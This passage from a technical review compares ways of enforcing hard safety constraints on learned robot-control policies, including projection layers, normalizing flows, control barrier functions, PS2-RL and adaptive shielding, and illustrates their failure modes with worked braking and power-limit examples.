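Exact projection and hand-built maps recompute the allowed set in each state, so their outputs stay inside the computed set for every input. On Half Cheetah, the sum of |torque × joint speed| must not exceed 20. If all six joints move at speed 10, the sizes of the torques may add up to at most 2, and at speed 40 the limit falls to 0.5. A gauge map or a projection puts the speeds into the formula, so it gets the set right at speed 40 even if the policy never moved that fast in training. The α-projection and radial squashing maps in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark do the same. They need a point inside the set in every state, and here zero torque works. Kasaura and colleagues assume that the designer knows the allowed set in advance, so their benchmark treats the computed set as the true one.

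A trained flow learns from examples how the set of allowed actions changes with speed. It contains no formula for the limit, so it may not continue the pattern at speeds outside those examples. If a flow trained at speeds up to 10 treats speed 40 like speed 10, its actions can use up to four times the power limit.

Min and Azizan tested their closed-form layer, HardNet, outside its training range. The task was to learn a function of one variable whose output had to stay within a known limit at each input. They trained the networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them at 401 points between −2 and 2. HardNet never broke the limit. A plain network, DC3 (which corrects its output iteratively) and a network trained with penalties each broke it at 205 to 212 points on average. If the test points were evenly spaced, only 160 lay outside the training range, so these three networks must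 have broken the limit inside it too.

HardNet's predictions were also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.16 against 1.15 for DC3, the next best. The constraints gave it some information about the function where it had no data. The guarantee still requires at least one allowed output and linearly independent constraints in every state, including new ones.

### Why a 97% accurate flow can fail 60% of the time

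FlowPG's Half Cheetah flow was 97.25% accurate when Brahmanage and colleagues tested it on random latent actions, but policies that used such a flow did much worse.

| FlowPG on Half Cheetah | Forbidden before correction |
|---|---|
| Flow alone, random latent actions | 2.75% |
| Trained policy, tested by Hung and colleagues | 22% |
| During training, in the CV-Flow experiments | 61.1% |
| Final policy, in the CV-Flow experiments | 60.6% |

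All three papers set the power limit at 20, but the joint speeds used to train the flow may have differed. The FlowPG paper doesn't state them. Brahmanage and colleagues trained CV-Flow's flow on speeds from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15, but don't say whether they used the same speeds for the FlowPG baseline's flow. One hint that the original speeds were different is that 4.70% of random actions were allowed in the FlowPG paper, whereas roughly 14% would be allowed with speeds drawn from that Gaussian. The figures in the table are therefore not strictly comparable, though a difference this large still needs an explanation. Random exploration during training can't be the main explanation, because the final policy broke the limit just as often.

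One possibility is that the policy reached joint speeds outside the flow's training range. CV-Flow's results with DDPG suggest this. On Half Cheetah, 34.9% of proposed actions were forbidden, compared with at most 7.3% on the other seven tasks. It was also the only one of the eight tasks where the constraint depended on speeds with no fixed bound. Brahmanage and colleagues chose the training speeds for this task by running an unconstrained agent and measuring how widely its speeds varied, but a policy trained later may well move differently.

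Another possibility is that training pushes the policy toward the flow's errors, because it favours the latent actions with the highest estimated value. Suppose the allowed torques run from −1 to 1 and the flow is f(z) = 1.001z, with z between −1 and 1. This flow is 99.9% accurate. If the largest torque earns the most reward, the policy outputs z = 1 every time and breaks the limit at every step, though only by 0.001. Half Cheetah rewards running fast, which takes power, so its best actions probably lie near the limit. The flow's errors are near the limit too, since FlowPG's forbidden outputs were mostly close to the allowed set. FlowPG also doesn't penalise corrections, so little in training pushes the policy away from the limit.

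The comparison between DDPG and SAC supports this second explanation. With SAC, CV-Flow's rate on Half Cheetah was only 5.0%. The SAC policy also had a higher return than the DDPG policy (9,181 against 8,171), so it probably didn't achieve the low rate by moving more slowly. More likely, its entropy bonus kept the latent actions near the centre, where the flow is more reliable. The comparison is confounded, though, because the two versions also train their critics differently.

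The Reacher disc is the same in every state, so unfamiliar states are unlikely to cause violations there. When Hung and colleagues ran FlowPG's original code on Reacher, about 5% of the policy's actions were forbidden, compared with 0.02% when the flow was given random latent actions. In the CV-Flow experiments, the rate on the same task was only 0.03%, so details of the set-up evidently matter too.

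Both explanations probably contribute on Half Cheetah. As a simple test to separate them, an engineer could record the states that the trained policy visits and feed the flow random latent actions in those states. If most outputs are forbidden, the states are the problem, and if most are allowed, the policy's choice of latent actions is. Brahmanage and colleagues don't report this test in either paper, but they suggest updating the flow during learning with newly encountered states. This would address unfamiliar states but not a policy that exploits errors.

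At a violation rate of 60%, FlowPG's fallback projection runs about 600 times in 1,000 steps, rather than the roughly 27 expected from the accuracy test.

### When the constraint itself is learned

Four of the CV-Flow tasks have limits on the state, such as not touching a wall, and the layer has to learn which actions respect them. The layer uses the linear rule from Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, c(s) + w(s)ᵀa ≤ 0, with w fitted to data from a random agent. An episode ends as soon as the ball or spaceship breaks the true limit. The table shows the percentage of training episodes that ended this way.

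| | Ball, 1D | Ball, 3D | Spaceship, corridor | Spaceship, arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with projection | 0 | 16.0 | 54.3 | 51.7 |
| SAC with projection | 0 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 13.6 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 0 | 0 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| FlowPG | 0 | 4.1 | 59.1 | 29.3 |
| CV-Flow | 0 | 0.4 | 12.1 | 10.8 |

These violations occurred even though every method projected forbidden actions onto the learned set before executing them. The executed action therefore satisfied the learned rule whenever any action could, so the spaceship hit the wall because the rule was wrong, not because the projection layer failed to enforce it.

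The percentages are per episode, so they aren't comparable with the per-step rates for Half Cheetah. If an episode lasted 100 steps, a failure in 12% of episodes would mean a violation on about 0.13% of steps.

Distribution shift is a possible cause. A random agent mostly drifts, while a trained one flies towards its target, so w may be poorly fitted to the states the trained agent visits. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The effect of an action may not be linear even in familiar states, and a fast spaceship can't stop in one step. Dalal and colleagues' layer, also fitted to random actions, had no violations on the same four tasks, but it kept a margin from the walls. Brahmanage and colleagues don't describe such a margin, and its absence could explain more of the failures than distribution shift does. Comparing the model's prediction error on states from the random agent and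 from the trained policy would show how much shift contributes.

The failure rate also depends on the policy, and ranged from 11% to 92% in the arena with the same kind of learned rule. A spaceship that stays in the middle of the free space rarely exposes errors in the rule. The Frank-Wolfe method, which moves towards extreme points of the allowed set, may expose them more often.

### How a small error becomes a violation

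Projection is sensitive to errors in the constraint because it puts corrected actions on the boundary. Suppose the true upper limit on a torque is 1, but the layer uses 1.05. Every proposal above 1.05 becomes 1.05 and breaks the true limit by 0.05. If the proposals follow a standard Gaussian, 15.9% of executed actions exceed 1, the same share as with no layer, although the layer limits each violation to 0.05.

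HardNet also puts corrected outputs exactly on the estimated bound, whereas a gauge map spreads its outputs over the whole set. If the lower limit is −1, the true upper limit is 1 and the estimated upper limit is 1.05, only 0.05/2.05, or 2.4%, of evenly spread outputs exceed the true limit. The gauge map loses this advantage if the reward draws the policy to the edge of the set.

A *safety margin* repairs the error if the designer knows how large it can be. Let b be the true limit and b̂ the estimate, and suppose they differ by at most ε. Then b̂ − ε ≤ b, so a layer that enforces

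g(s, a) ≤ b̂ − ε

also satisfies the true constraint g(s, a) ≤ b. With ε = 0.05 and an estimate of 1.05, the layer enforces a limit of 1, and nothing is lost. But if the estimate is 0.95, the layer enforces 0.90 and gives up a tenth of the torque. In general, the enforced limit lies somewhere between b − 2ε and b.

How much a margin hurts performance depends on the task. Shrinking the set of allowed actions by 5% in each of six directions removes 26% of its volume, but the strongest action in any direction loses only 5%. Margins can also rule out every position, as when a robot has 0.08 of free space between two walls and must keep a margin of 0.05 from each.

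For the learned rule c + wᵀa ≤ 0, the error depends on the action. If the estimate of w is off by a vector of length at most ε, then wᵀa is off by at most ε‖a‖, and the safe rule is

c + wᵀa + ε‖a‖ ≤ 0.

In the earlier example with c = −0.2 and w = (1, 0.5), projection returned (0.12, 0.16). This action has length 0.2, so with ε = 0.05 it needs a margin of only 0.01. A fixed margin that covers all torques between −1 and 1 must be 0.07, because such an action can be up to √2 long. With this fixed margin, the projection keeps its closed form but returns (0.063, 0.132), which is more cautious than necessary. Using the margin ε‖a‖ instead keeps the problem convex, but generally requires a solver.

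Sensor or motor noise has a similar effect. Suppose each speed reading on Half Cheetah has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5%, and all six joints use equal power. If the layer projects an action to a computed power of 20, the true power exceeds 20 about half the time. Enforcing a limit of 19 instead reduces this to about 0.5%, because the independent errors partly cancel. But if all six sensors read 10% too low, a computed power of 19 would really be about 21.

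*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) found that an entropy bonus like SAC's biases learning towards states with many viable future actions, which makes the policy less likely to break a constraint when noise disturbs its actions. The policies in the paper use penalties instead of hard constraints, so the result doesn't show how a projection layer behaves under noise. It does suggest that training the network that proposes actions with an entropy bonus could keep it further from the constraint boundary.

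A designer rarely knows the error bound ε for a learned constraint. Future errors can exceed the largest error in a test set. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, a margin of 0.05 still leaves about 6 violations per 1,000 actions at the edge of the enforced set. Errors may be larger in unfamiliar states, and the data used to choose the margin don't show by how much.

The computed set can also be too small. When Min and Azizan steered a wheeled robot around two obstacles, their constraint ruled out more than collisions. In one plotted run, the network trained with penalties broke the constraint but seems to have hit neither obstacle. Violations of a computed constraint can therefore overstate the danger. The spaceship results show the opposite error, since a policy can comply perfectly with a computed constraint and still be unsafe.

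### Allowed actions that don't do the job

Even in familiar conditions, a policy that keeps to its limits can still fail at its task. Ma and colleagues tested joint position limits on π0.5, and every safeguard enforced them perfectly. The policy's success rate at lifting a pot was 99% to 100% with each safeguard, but its success rate at hanging a mug ranged from 21% with projection to 34% with ActSafeGuard. Without a safeguard, its success rate at hanging a mug was also 21%.

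Unfamiliar conditions can reduce success much further. In *NF-VLA*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a normalizing flow with no hard constraints to turn camera images and a written instruction into chunks of ten robot actions. The policy succeeded in 98.35% of 2,000 episodes on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On 10,030 altered versions of such tasks from the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, success fell to 72.6% without further training.

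| What changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Lighting | 96.9% |
| Background | 87.4% |
| Object layout | 83.7% |
| Sensor noise | 75.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 64.8% |
| Camera position | 57.0% |
| Robot's starting state | 53.8% |

A gauge map on the joint limits would keep every action within them in all these tasks, provided the joint readings were correct. It wouldn't help the robot locate the object after the camera moved. The result for starting states matters most for constrained policies, because a safety filter such as AEGIS can itself push an arm into unfamiliar positions. The 53.8% was the best result in the comparison, and the original π0 scored 6%.

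### Whether likelihood can warn of unfamiliar inputs

A robot that recognised an unfamiliar situation could slow down or ask for help. Flows seem well suited to recognising such situations because they give the exact likelihood of every action. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (Li, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, 2025) presents this likelihood as a measure of uncertainty for two-armed robots.

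One version of Li and colleagues' policy draws 128 action sequences and executes the most likely one. On a simulated hammering task, this raised the success rate from 37% to 50%, with 100 trials for each version. Likelihood can therefore help rank actions within one state. Li and colleagues didn't test whether likelihood falls in unfamiliar states, and there is good reason to doubt that it would.

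The likelihood of a state and an action together splits into two parts:

log p(s, a) = log p(s) + log π(a|s).

A state's familiarity depends on log p(s), but the policy learns only log π(a|s). Action probabilities add up to 1 in every state, familiar or not, so some actions always have a high density.

Suppose a policy draws one action from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The average log-density of its own actions is −log σ − 1.42. Suppose also that the training states run from s = 0 to s = 1, and that σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 over that range because the task needs more precision near s = 1. The average log-density then rises from 0.19 to 0.88. If the network continues this trend to s = 2, σ halves again to 0.05 and the average rises to 1.58. The average log-density is therefore highest at s = 2, even though the policy has no training data there.

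Familiar states can also cause false alarms. If two paths around an obstacle are equally good, each gets half the probability, which lowers the log-density by 0.69. Choosing the best of 128 samples makes the problem worse because it raises the likelihood of the executed action in every state.

Hard constraints can also raise the likelihood of actions in states where the flow has had little training. A policy that spreads its actions evenly over the allowed set has a density of 1 divided by the set's volume. If the power limit alone determines the allowed set on Half Cheetah, doubling all six joint speeds halves the set in six directions, so its volume shrinks 64-fold and the log-density rises by 4.2. The flow may have had little training at these higher speeds.

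A separate flow could learn log p(s) from the training observations, but log p(s) often fails to identify unfamiliar images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report that a flow trained on clothing images gives higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. They found that flows learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are not specific to clothing. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) examines a related pattern, in which flows give simple images high likelihoods whether or not they are familiar.

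High density doesn't imply familiarity, even when the model is perfect. In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density is highest at the origin. A typical sample lies about 10 units away, and its log-density is lower by about 50. Samples near the origin almost never occur, yet a detector that flags only low-density inputs would miss them. One remedy is to flag inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. The 2024 paper finds that this can also fail, because some unfamiliar images have a typical likelihood.

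Changing the flow or its input may help. *InFlow* (2021) adds an attention mechanism to the flow, which then gave familiar face images much higher likelihoods than images from other datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision* (2023), which Li and colleagues cite as their own earlier research, describes Kirichenko and colleagues' proposal to train the flow on features from a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels. These results are for images, and a model of six joint speeds may well be more reliable. With only six numbers, though, an engineer could simply check whether each speed is within the training range.

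Constrained policies also offer more direct warning signs. The layer already checks every proposal, so the robot can count how often its flow breaks the constraint before correction. If the rate climbs from 3% to 60%, either the states are unfamiliar or the policy has learned to exploit the flow's errors. The robot can't detect a wrong constraint from this count, but if the constraint is learned, it can compare the predicted value c + wᵀa with the value of c that it measures one step later. If the gap exceeds the safety margin, the margin is too small for the current conditions.

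## Changed dynamics and safety over many steps

A layer can enforce a correct constraint on every action and still lead the system into a state with no allowed action left. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds, a layer checks that the car's next position is short of the wall. When the car is 1 m from the wall, full braking moves it 0.975 m, so the layer allows it. The car is then 2.5 cm from the wall at 9.5 m/s, and even full braking can't prevent a collision.

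A car at speed v that slows at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s², this is 10 m. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m, so if it starts braking 10 m from a wall, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A projection layer that requires the car to stop before the wall now has no feasible action to return, even though the policy and the constraint haven't changed.

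### Control-invariant sets

A set of states is *control-invariant* if some policy can keep the system inside it forever, from any starting state in the set. For a car at distance d from the wall, the largest such set contains the states with

d ≥ v²/(2b),

because full braking from any of them stops the car in time. The set d ≥ 0, which only says that the car hasn't hit the wall yet, isn't control-invariant. It includes the state 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s.

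The remedy is to allow only actions that keep the next state inside a control-invariant set. Every later state then has an allowed action too.

### Control barrier functions

SafeDiffuser uses a control barrier function to keep a sampler's steps inside the allowed set. The same kind of function, h(x), can keep a car or robot inside a control-invariant set if x is its physical state. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)a, so that the action a has a linear effect. The rule for actions is then

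∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)a) + αh(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. To qualify as a control barrier function, h must leave at least one available action that satisfies the rule in every state of the set.

The rule has the form c + wᵀa ≤ 0, with c = −∇hᵀf − αh and w = −gᵀ∇h, so a projection layer such as HardNet can enforce it.

For the car, take h = d − v²/(2b), which is how far from the wall it would stop if it braked fully now. Since d falls at rate v and v changes at rate a, the rule becomes

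a ≤ −b + αbh/v.

With b = 5, α = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the car may not accelerate when it is 20 m from the wall. At 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

The distance d alone wouldn't work as h, because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the action. The *relative degree* of a constraint is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) explains that a position limit has relative degree 1 if the actions set the robot's velocity, and 2 if they set its acceleration.

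### What the designer has to know

The rule requires the current state, the functions f and g, and the limits on the actions. If any of these is wrong, the computed set may not be control-invariant. For example, if a layer assumes a car can brake at 5 m/s² but the road allows only 4 m/s², the layer treats 10 m as enough distance to stop from 10 m/s, although the car needs 12.5 m.

Disturbances such as wind or a slope add an unknown term to the rate of change. If its size is at most ε, the rule has to hold in the worst case:

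∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)a) − ε‖∇h(x)‖ + αh(x) ≥ 0.

Sometimes the designer has to shrink the set as well as tighten the rule. Suppose a slope can accelerate the car forward by up to 1 m/s². At the edge of the original set, the tightened rule requires braking at 6 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver. The slope can leave only 4 m/s² of net braking, so the set has to shrink to d ≥ v²/8. Full braking then satisfies the rule at the new edge.

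### PS2-RL

The car's control-invariant set has a simple formula, but most robots' sets don't. The standard numerical method computes the set on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the car's two variables and 10²⁰ for a drone with ten.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids the grid by simulating a *backup policy*. Its method, PS2-RL, starts from a small base set, such as states close to hovering. A simple linear controller provably keeps the drone inside this set. From outside it, the backup policy tries to steer the drone in. The states from which the drone arrives within a time limit without breaking the constraint form a control-invariant set, because the drone can always follow the backup policy. For the car, full braking is a backup policy and standing still in front of the wall is a base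 set.

The first of two training phases trains the backup policy by reinforcement learning. A safe arrival after N steps is worth βᴺ, with β below 1, and any other outcome is worth 0, so the policy learns to arrive safely and quickly. With β = 0.9, a safe arrival is worth 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.12 after 20. A poor backup policy makes the control-invariant set smaller but not unsafe, because the set includes only states from which the simulated backup succeeds. The designer therefore has to prove safety only for the base set and its controller.

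The second phase trains the task policy with a projection layer at its end. At every step, the layer does the following:

1. It simulates the backup policy from the current state.
2. It computes how a small change in the current state would alter each point of the simulated path.
3. It uses these sensitivities to write a barrier rule for each point, which is linear in the action.
4. It projects the proposed action onto the actions that satisfy all the rules and the motor limits.

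Inside the control-invariant set, the backup policy's own action always satisfies these rules, so the layer always has something to return.

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks whose target paths deliberately break the limits. A vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 m to each side, but it must stay within 1.8 m of the centre. A drone follows a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m, but it must stay below a 3 m ceiling. They trained each method ten times and tested each run on 1,000 episodes. The table shows the typical distance from the target path and the share of episodes without a violation.

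| | Vehicle, error | Vehicle, safe | Drone, error | Drone, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC, Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Barrier function fixed in advance | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

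The error can't reach zero without breaking the limits. A drone that followed the target path perfectly but stopped at 1.8 m would still have an error of about 0.35 m, so 0.53 m is fairly close to the best safe result. The learned backup policy helps because it can recover from more states. It recovered the drone from 69% of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for the hand-designed policy.

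When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained drone policy, no episode was safe. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse. Safety therefore comes entirely from the layer, and training with it improves tracking. Each decision for the drone took 0.62 ms, and training the task policy took almost 13 hours.

The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics that the layer knows exactly, no disturbances, and a starting state inside the control-invariant set. The test used the same equations of motion as the layer, so the 100% figures confirm that the method works under these assumptions but don't show what happens when the dynamics change. If a drone's motors lost a fifth of their thrust, the layer would still simulate recoveries that the drone could no longer perform. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future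 work.

### POLICEd RL

POLICEd RL is an earlier method that doesn't need the equations of motion. It puts a buffer zone in front of a linear limit on the state and forces the policy network to be affine there, so the action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. The designer then checks only the corners of the buffer.

Checking the corners of the buffer is enough. Suppose an affine model predicts how fast the state moves away from the limit, with an error of at most ε anywhere in the buffer. If the true speed away from the limit is at least 2ε at every corner, the predicted speed there must be at least ε. With an affine policy, the prediction is also affine, so its minimum lies at a corner and it is at least ε throughout the buffer. The true system therefore never moves towards the limit inside the buffer and can't cross it.

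The designer has to estimate ε from data, then repeat the estimate and the check if the dynamics change. The number of corners can also grow quickly with dimension, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024. The guarantee applies only after training has produced a policy that passes the check, but the robot then needs no solver.

The original method handles only constraints of relative degree 1, which excludes the braking car. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) extended this method in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, using the affine region to slow the system before it reaches the limit. They demonstrated this on a pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. Both methods assume deterministic dynamics.

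### Adaptive shielding

Another option is to measure the new dynamics while the robot operates. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots in settings where gravity, mass and friction change from one episode to the next. Such changes are hard to handle even for a policy that receives the new values as input. In the paper's tests of six existing algorithms on a simple simulated robot, the total cost of violations rose from 18.0 with fixed dynamics to 38.4 with varying ones.

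Their method predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g are neural networks that Kwon and colleagues train beforehand on 1,000 episodes with varied dynamics. During use, only the weights b change, and a least-squares fit to recent transitions finds them quickly. For the car, one weight could represent braking strength. If full braking for 0.1 seconds lowers the speed by 0.41, 0.39 and 0.40 m/s in three trials, the fit gives a deceleration of 4 m/s². The policy also receives the weights as input, so it can adapt its behaviour without retraining.

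When the robot comes near a hazard, a *shield* draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. It keeps a candidate only if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the minimum by more than 2Γ, where Γ is a bound on the prediction error. The factor of 2 covers errors in the positions of both the robot and the obstacle. The shield then picks at random from the candidates with the largest margins. Training also discourages actions with high expected long-term costs, so the published results usually reflect both the shield and the training.

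### Conformal prediction

The bound Γ comes from *conformal prediction*, which turns past errors into a margin for the next one. Take t past errors and a permitted failure rate δ, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and let Γ be the one at position

q = ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The next error is then at most Γ with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 past errors and δ = 2%, q is 99, so Γ is the second-largest error.

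The proof assumes the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest 99 is 99/101, or 98%. This holds even if the model is poor, and for any distribution of errors. However, a 2% failure rate requires at least 49 past errors, a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999, and no finite number of past errors brings the rate to zero.

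On a moving robot, exchangeability can fail for several reasons:

- Successive errors are related, because each state follows from the one before.
- The dynamics can change partway through an episode, as when a car drives onto ice.
- The robot may behave differently after calibration. A car that cruises at constant speed learns nothing about its brakes, so its past errors can all be small when it first needs to stop.
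- The shield favours candidates with large predicted margins, and some of those margins are large only because the prediction is wrong.

Kwon and colleagues treated the transitions within an episode as exchangeable in the first version of their paper, but stated in the January 2026 revision that they aren't. They therefore use *adaptive conformal prediction*, a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès. In its standard form, the margin widens after each error that exceeds it and narrows slightly after each one that doesn't. For δ = 2%, one miss widens the margin as much as 49 successes narrow it, so over a long run about 2% of errors exceed it even if conditions shift. Like a Lagrange multiplier, though, this rule reacts only after something has gone wrong, so it can't prevent a collision that happens on the first miss.

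The shield also has no margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, when it is still collecting errors and has the least information about the new dynamics.

### Tests on unseen dynamics

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with four tasks each. The tests on unseen dynamics scaled properties such as gravity, mass and friction to 0.15–0.3 or 1.7–2.5 times their normal values in each episode. Three of the four tasks also had two extra hazards. In a further test on Half Cheetah, 14 properties ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times their normal values in training, and from 0.4 to 0.7 or from 1.3 to 1.6 times in the test.

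The full method didn't eliminate violations, but it had one of the best combinations of reward and safety on every task, even though it had to infer the true parameter values that the competing algorithms were given. The paper reports these results only as plots, without violation rates, and each point averages three trained policies.

The paper gives violation rates for the end of training, when the dynamics varied within the training range. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation for two multiplier methods, each with and without the shield and the safety term. The shield chose from ten candidates.

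| | PPO-Lagrangian | With shield | RCPO | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 3.35 | 2.86 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Point robot, button | 2.94 | 2.87 | 1.69 | 1.98 |
| Point robot, push | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Point robot, circle | 13.38 | 2.42 | 2.47 | 2.16 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.79 | 2.23 | 1.84 |
| Car, button | 3.58 | 3.35 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| Car, push | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
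| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.01 | 1.58 | 1.44 |

The shield helped a lot on the circle tasks with PPO-Lagrangian. Most other differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and with RCPO the rate rose on four of the eight tasks. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which can lead the shield to choose the wrong candidate. In an earlier set of runs, the shield intervened on 6–23% of steps and lengthened episodes by at most 14%.

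Their theorem says that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 5%, the limit is 6.9%. Even with ε̄ = 0 it is 2%, or 20 violations in 1,000 steps, and five of the eight unshielded RCPO results in the table are already below that. The method is useful for reducing violations, but it doesn't enforce a hard constraint.

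### Worst-case and adaptive margins

Suppose the car's brakes can slow it at anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², depending on the road. The table shows the drawback of each kind of margin when the car approaches at 10 m/s and brakes fully at the last moment the layer allows.

| Braking the layer assumes | Braking starts at | True braking 5 m/s² | True braking 4 m/s² | True braking 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
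| 5 m/s² | 10 m | stops at the wall | hits it at 4.5 m/s | hits it at 6.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | stops 2.5 m short | stops at the wall | hits it at 5.0 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | stops 6.7 m short | stops 4.2 m short | stops at the wall |

A worst-case margin based on braking at 3 m/s² never fails within the stated range, but on a dry road it makes the car brake 6.7 m earlier than necessary. An adaptive margin can recover most of that distance. If several hard stops show braking of 5 m/s² with an error of at most 0.3 m/s², the layer can assume 4.7 m/s² and start braking at 10.6 m. However, the adaptive margin's guarantee holds only most of the time, and only if the recent stops are a good guide to the next one.

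On ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, the worst-case layer's margin is wrong from the start, and its calculation includes no check that would detect the error. An adaptive layer can detect the change, but only if the car brakes early enough to measure it.

Combining a worst-case assumption with measurements is safer than using either alone. The layer can start with that assumption and relax it only as measurements rule out weak brakes. Relaxing is harmless if the measurements are right, since every state in the smaller control-invariant set also belongs to the larger one. Tightening is riskier because the car may already be outside the smaller set. For example, if the estimated braking deceleration drops from 5 to 4 m/s² when the car is 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the car is outside the new set because it now needs 12.5 m to stop.

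*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, also combines a learned linear model of the dynamics with a robust barrier rule, applied over several future steps. It reports significantly fewer violations, which again is weaker than a guarantee of none.

### When no action is allowed

If the dynamics change enough, any of these layers can have an empty allowed set, so the designer needs to decide in advance what the system will do in that case.

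The natural fallback in PS2-RL is the backup policy, which PS2-RL already simulates at every step. This policy is also a sensible choice if the solver fails or misses its deadline. It may not succeed outside the control-invariant set, but it was trained to reach safety from difficult states.

When no candidate passes the check, Kwon and colleagues' shield executes the one with the largest predicted margin. This resembles a slack variable, which also allows the smallest possible violation. For the car, it would mean braking as hard as possible. In other situations, looking only one step ahead can fail, for example if a robot backs away from the nearest obstacle into a corner.

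A good fallback can make a violation less severe even when it can't prevent it. From 10 m away with braking of 4 m/s², the barrier function is h = 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 m. The barrier rule would require h to rise, which the brakes can't achieve. Full braking keeps h at −2.5 m, so the car still hits the wall, but at 4.5 m/s and with 20% of its original kinetic energy.

The designer has to choose a resting state that suits the machine and check that the system can reach it with weakened motors. Braking works for some robots, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, so it needs a fallback such as hovering or landing. Kwon and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the shield intervenes, because frequent interventions can be a sign that the robot has left the conditions in which its guarantee is reliable.
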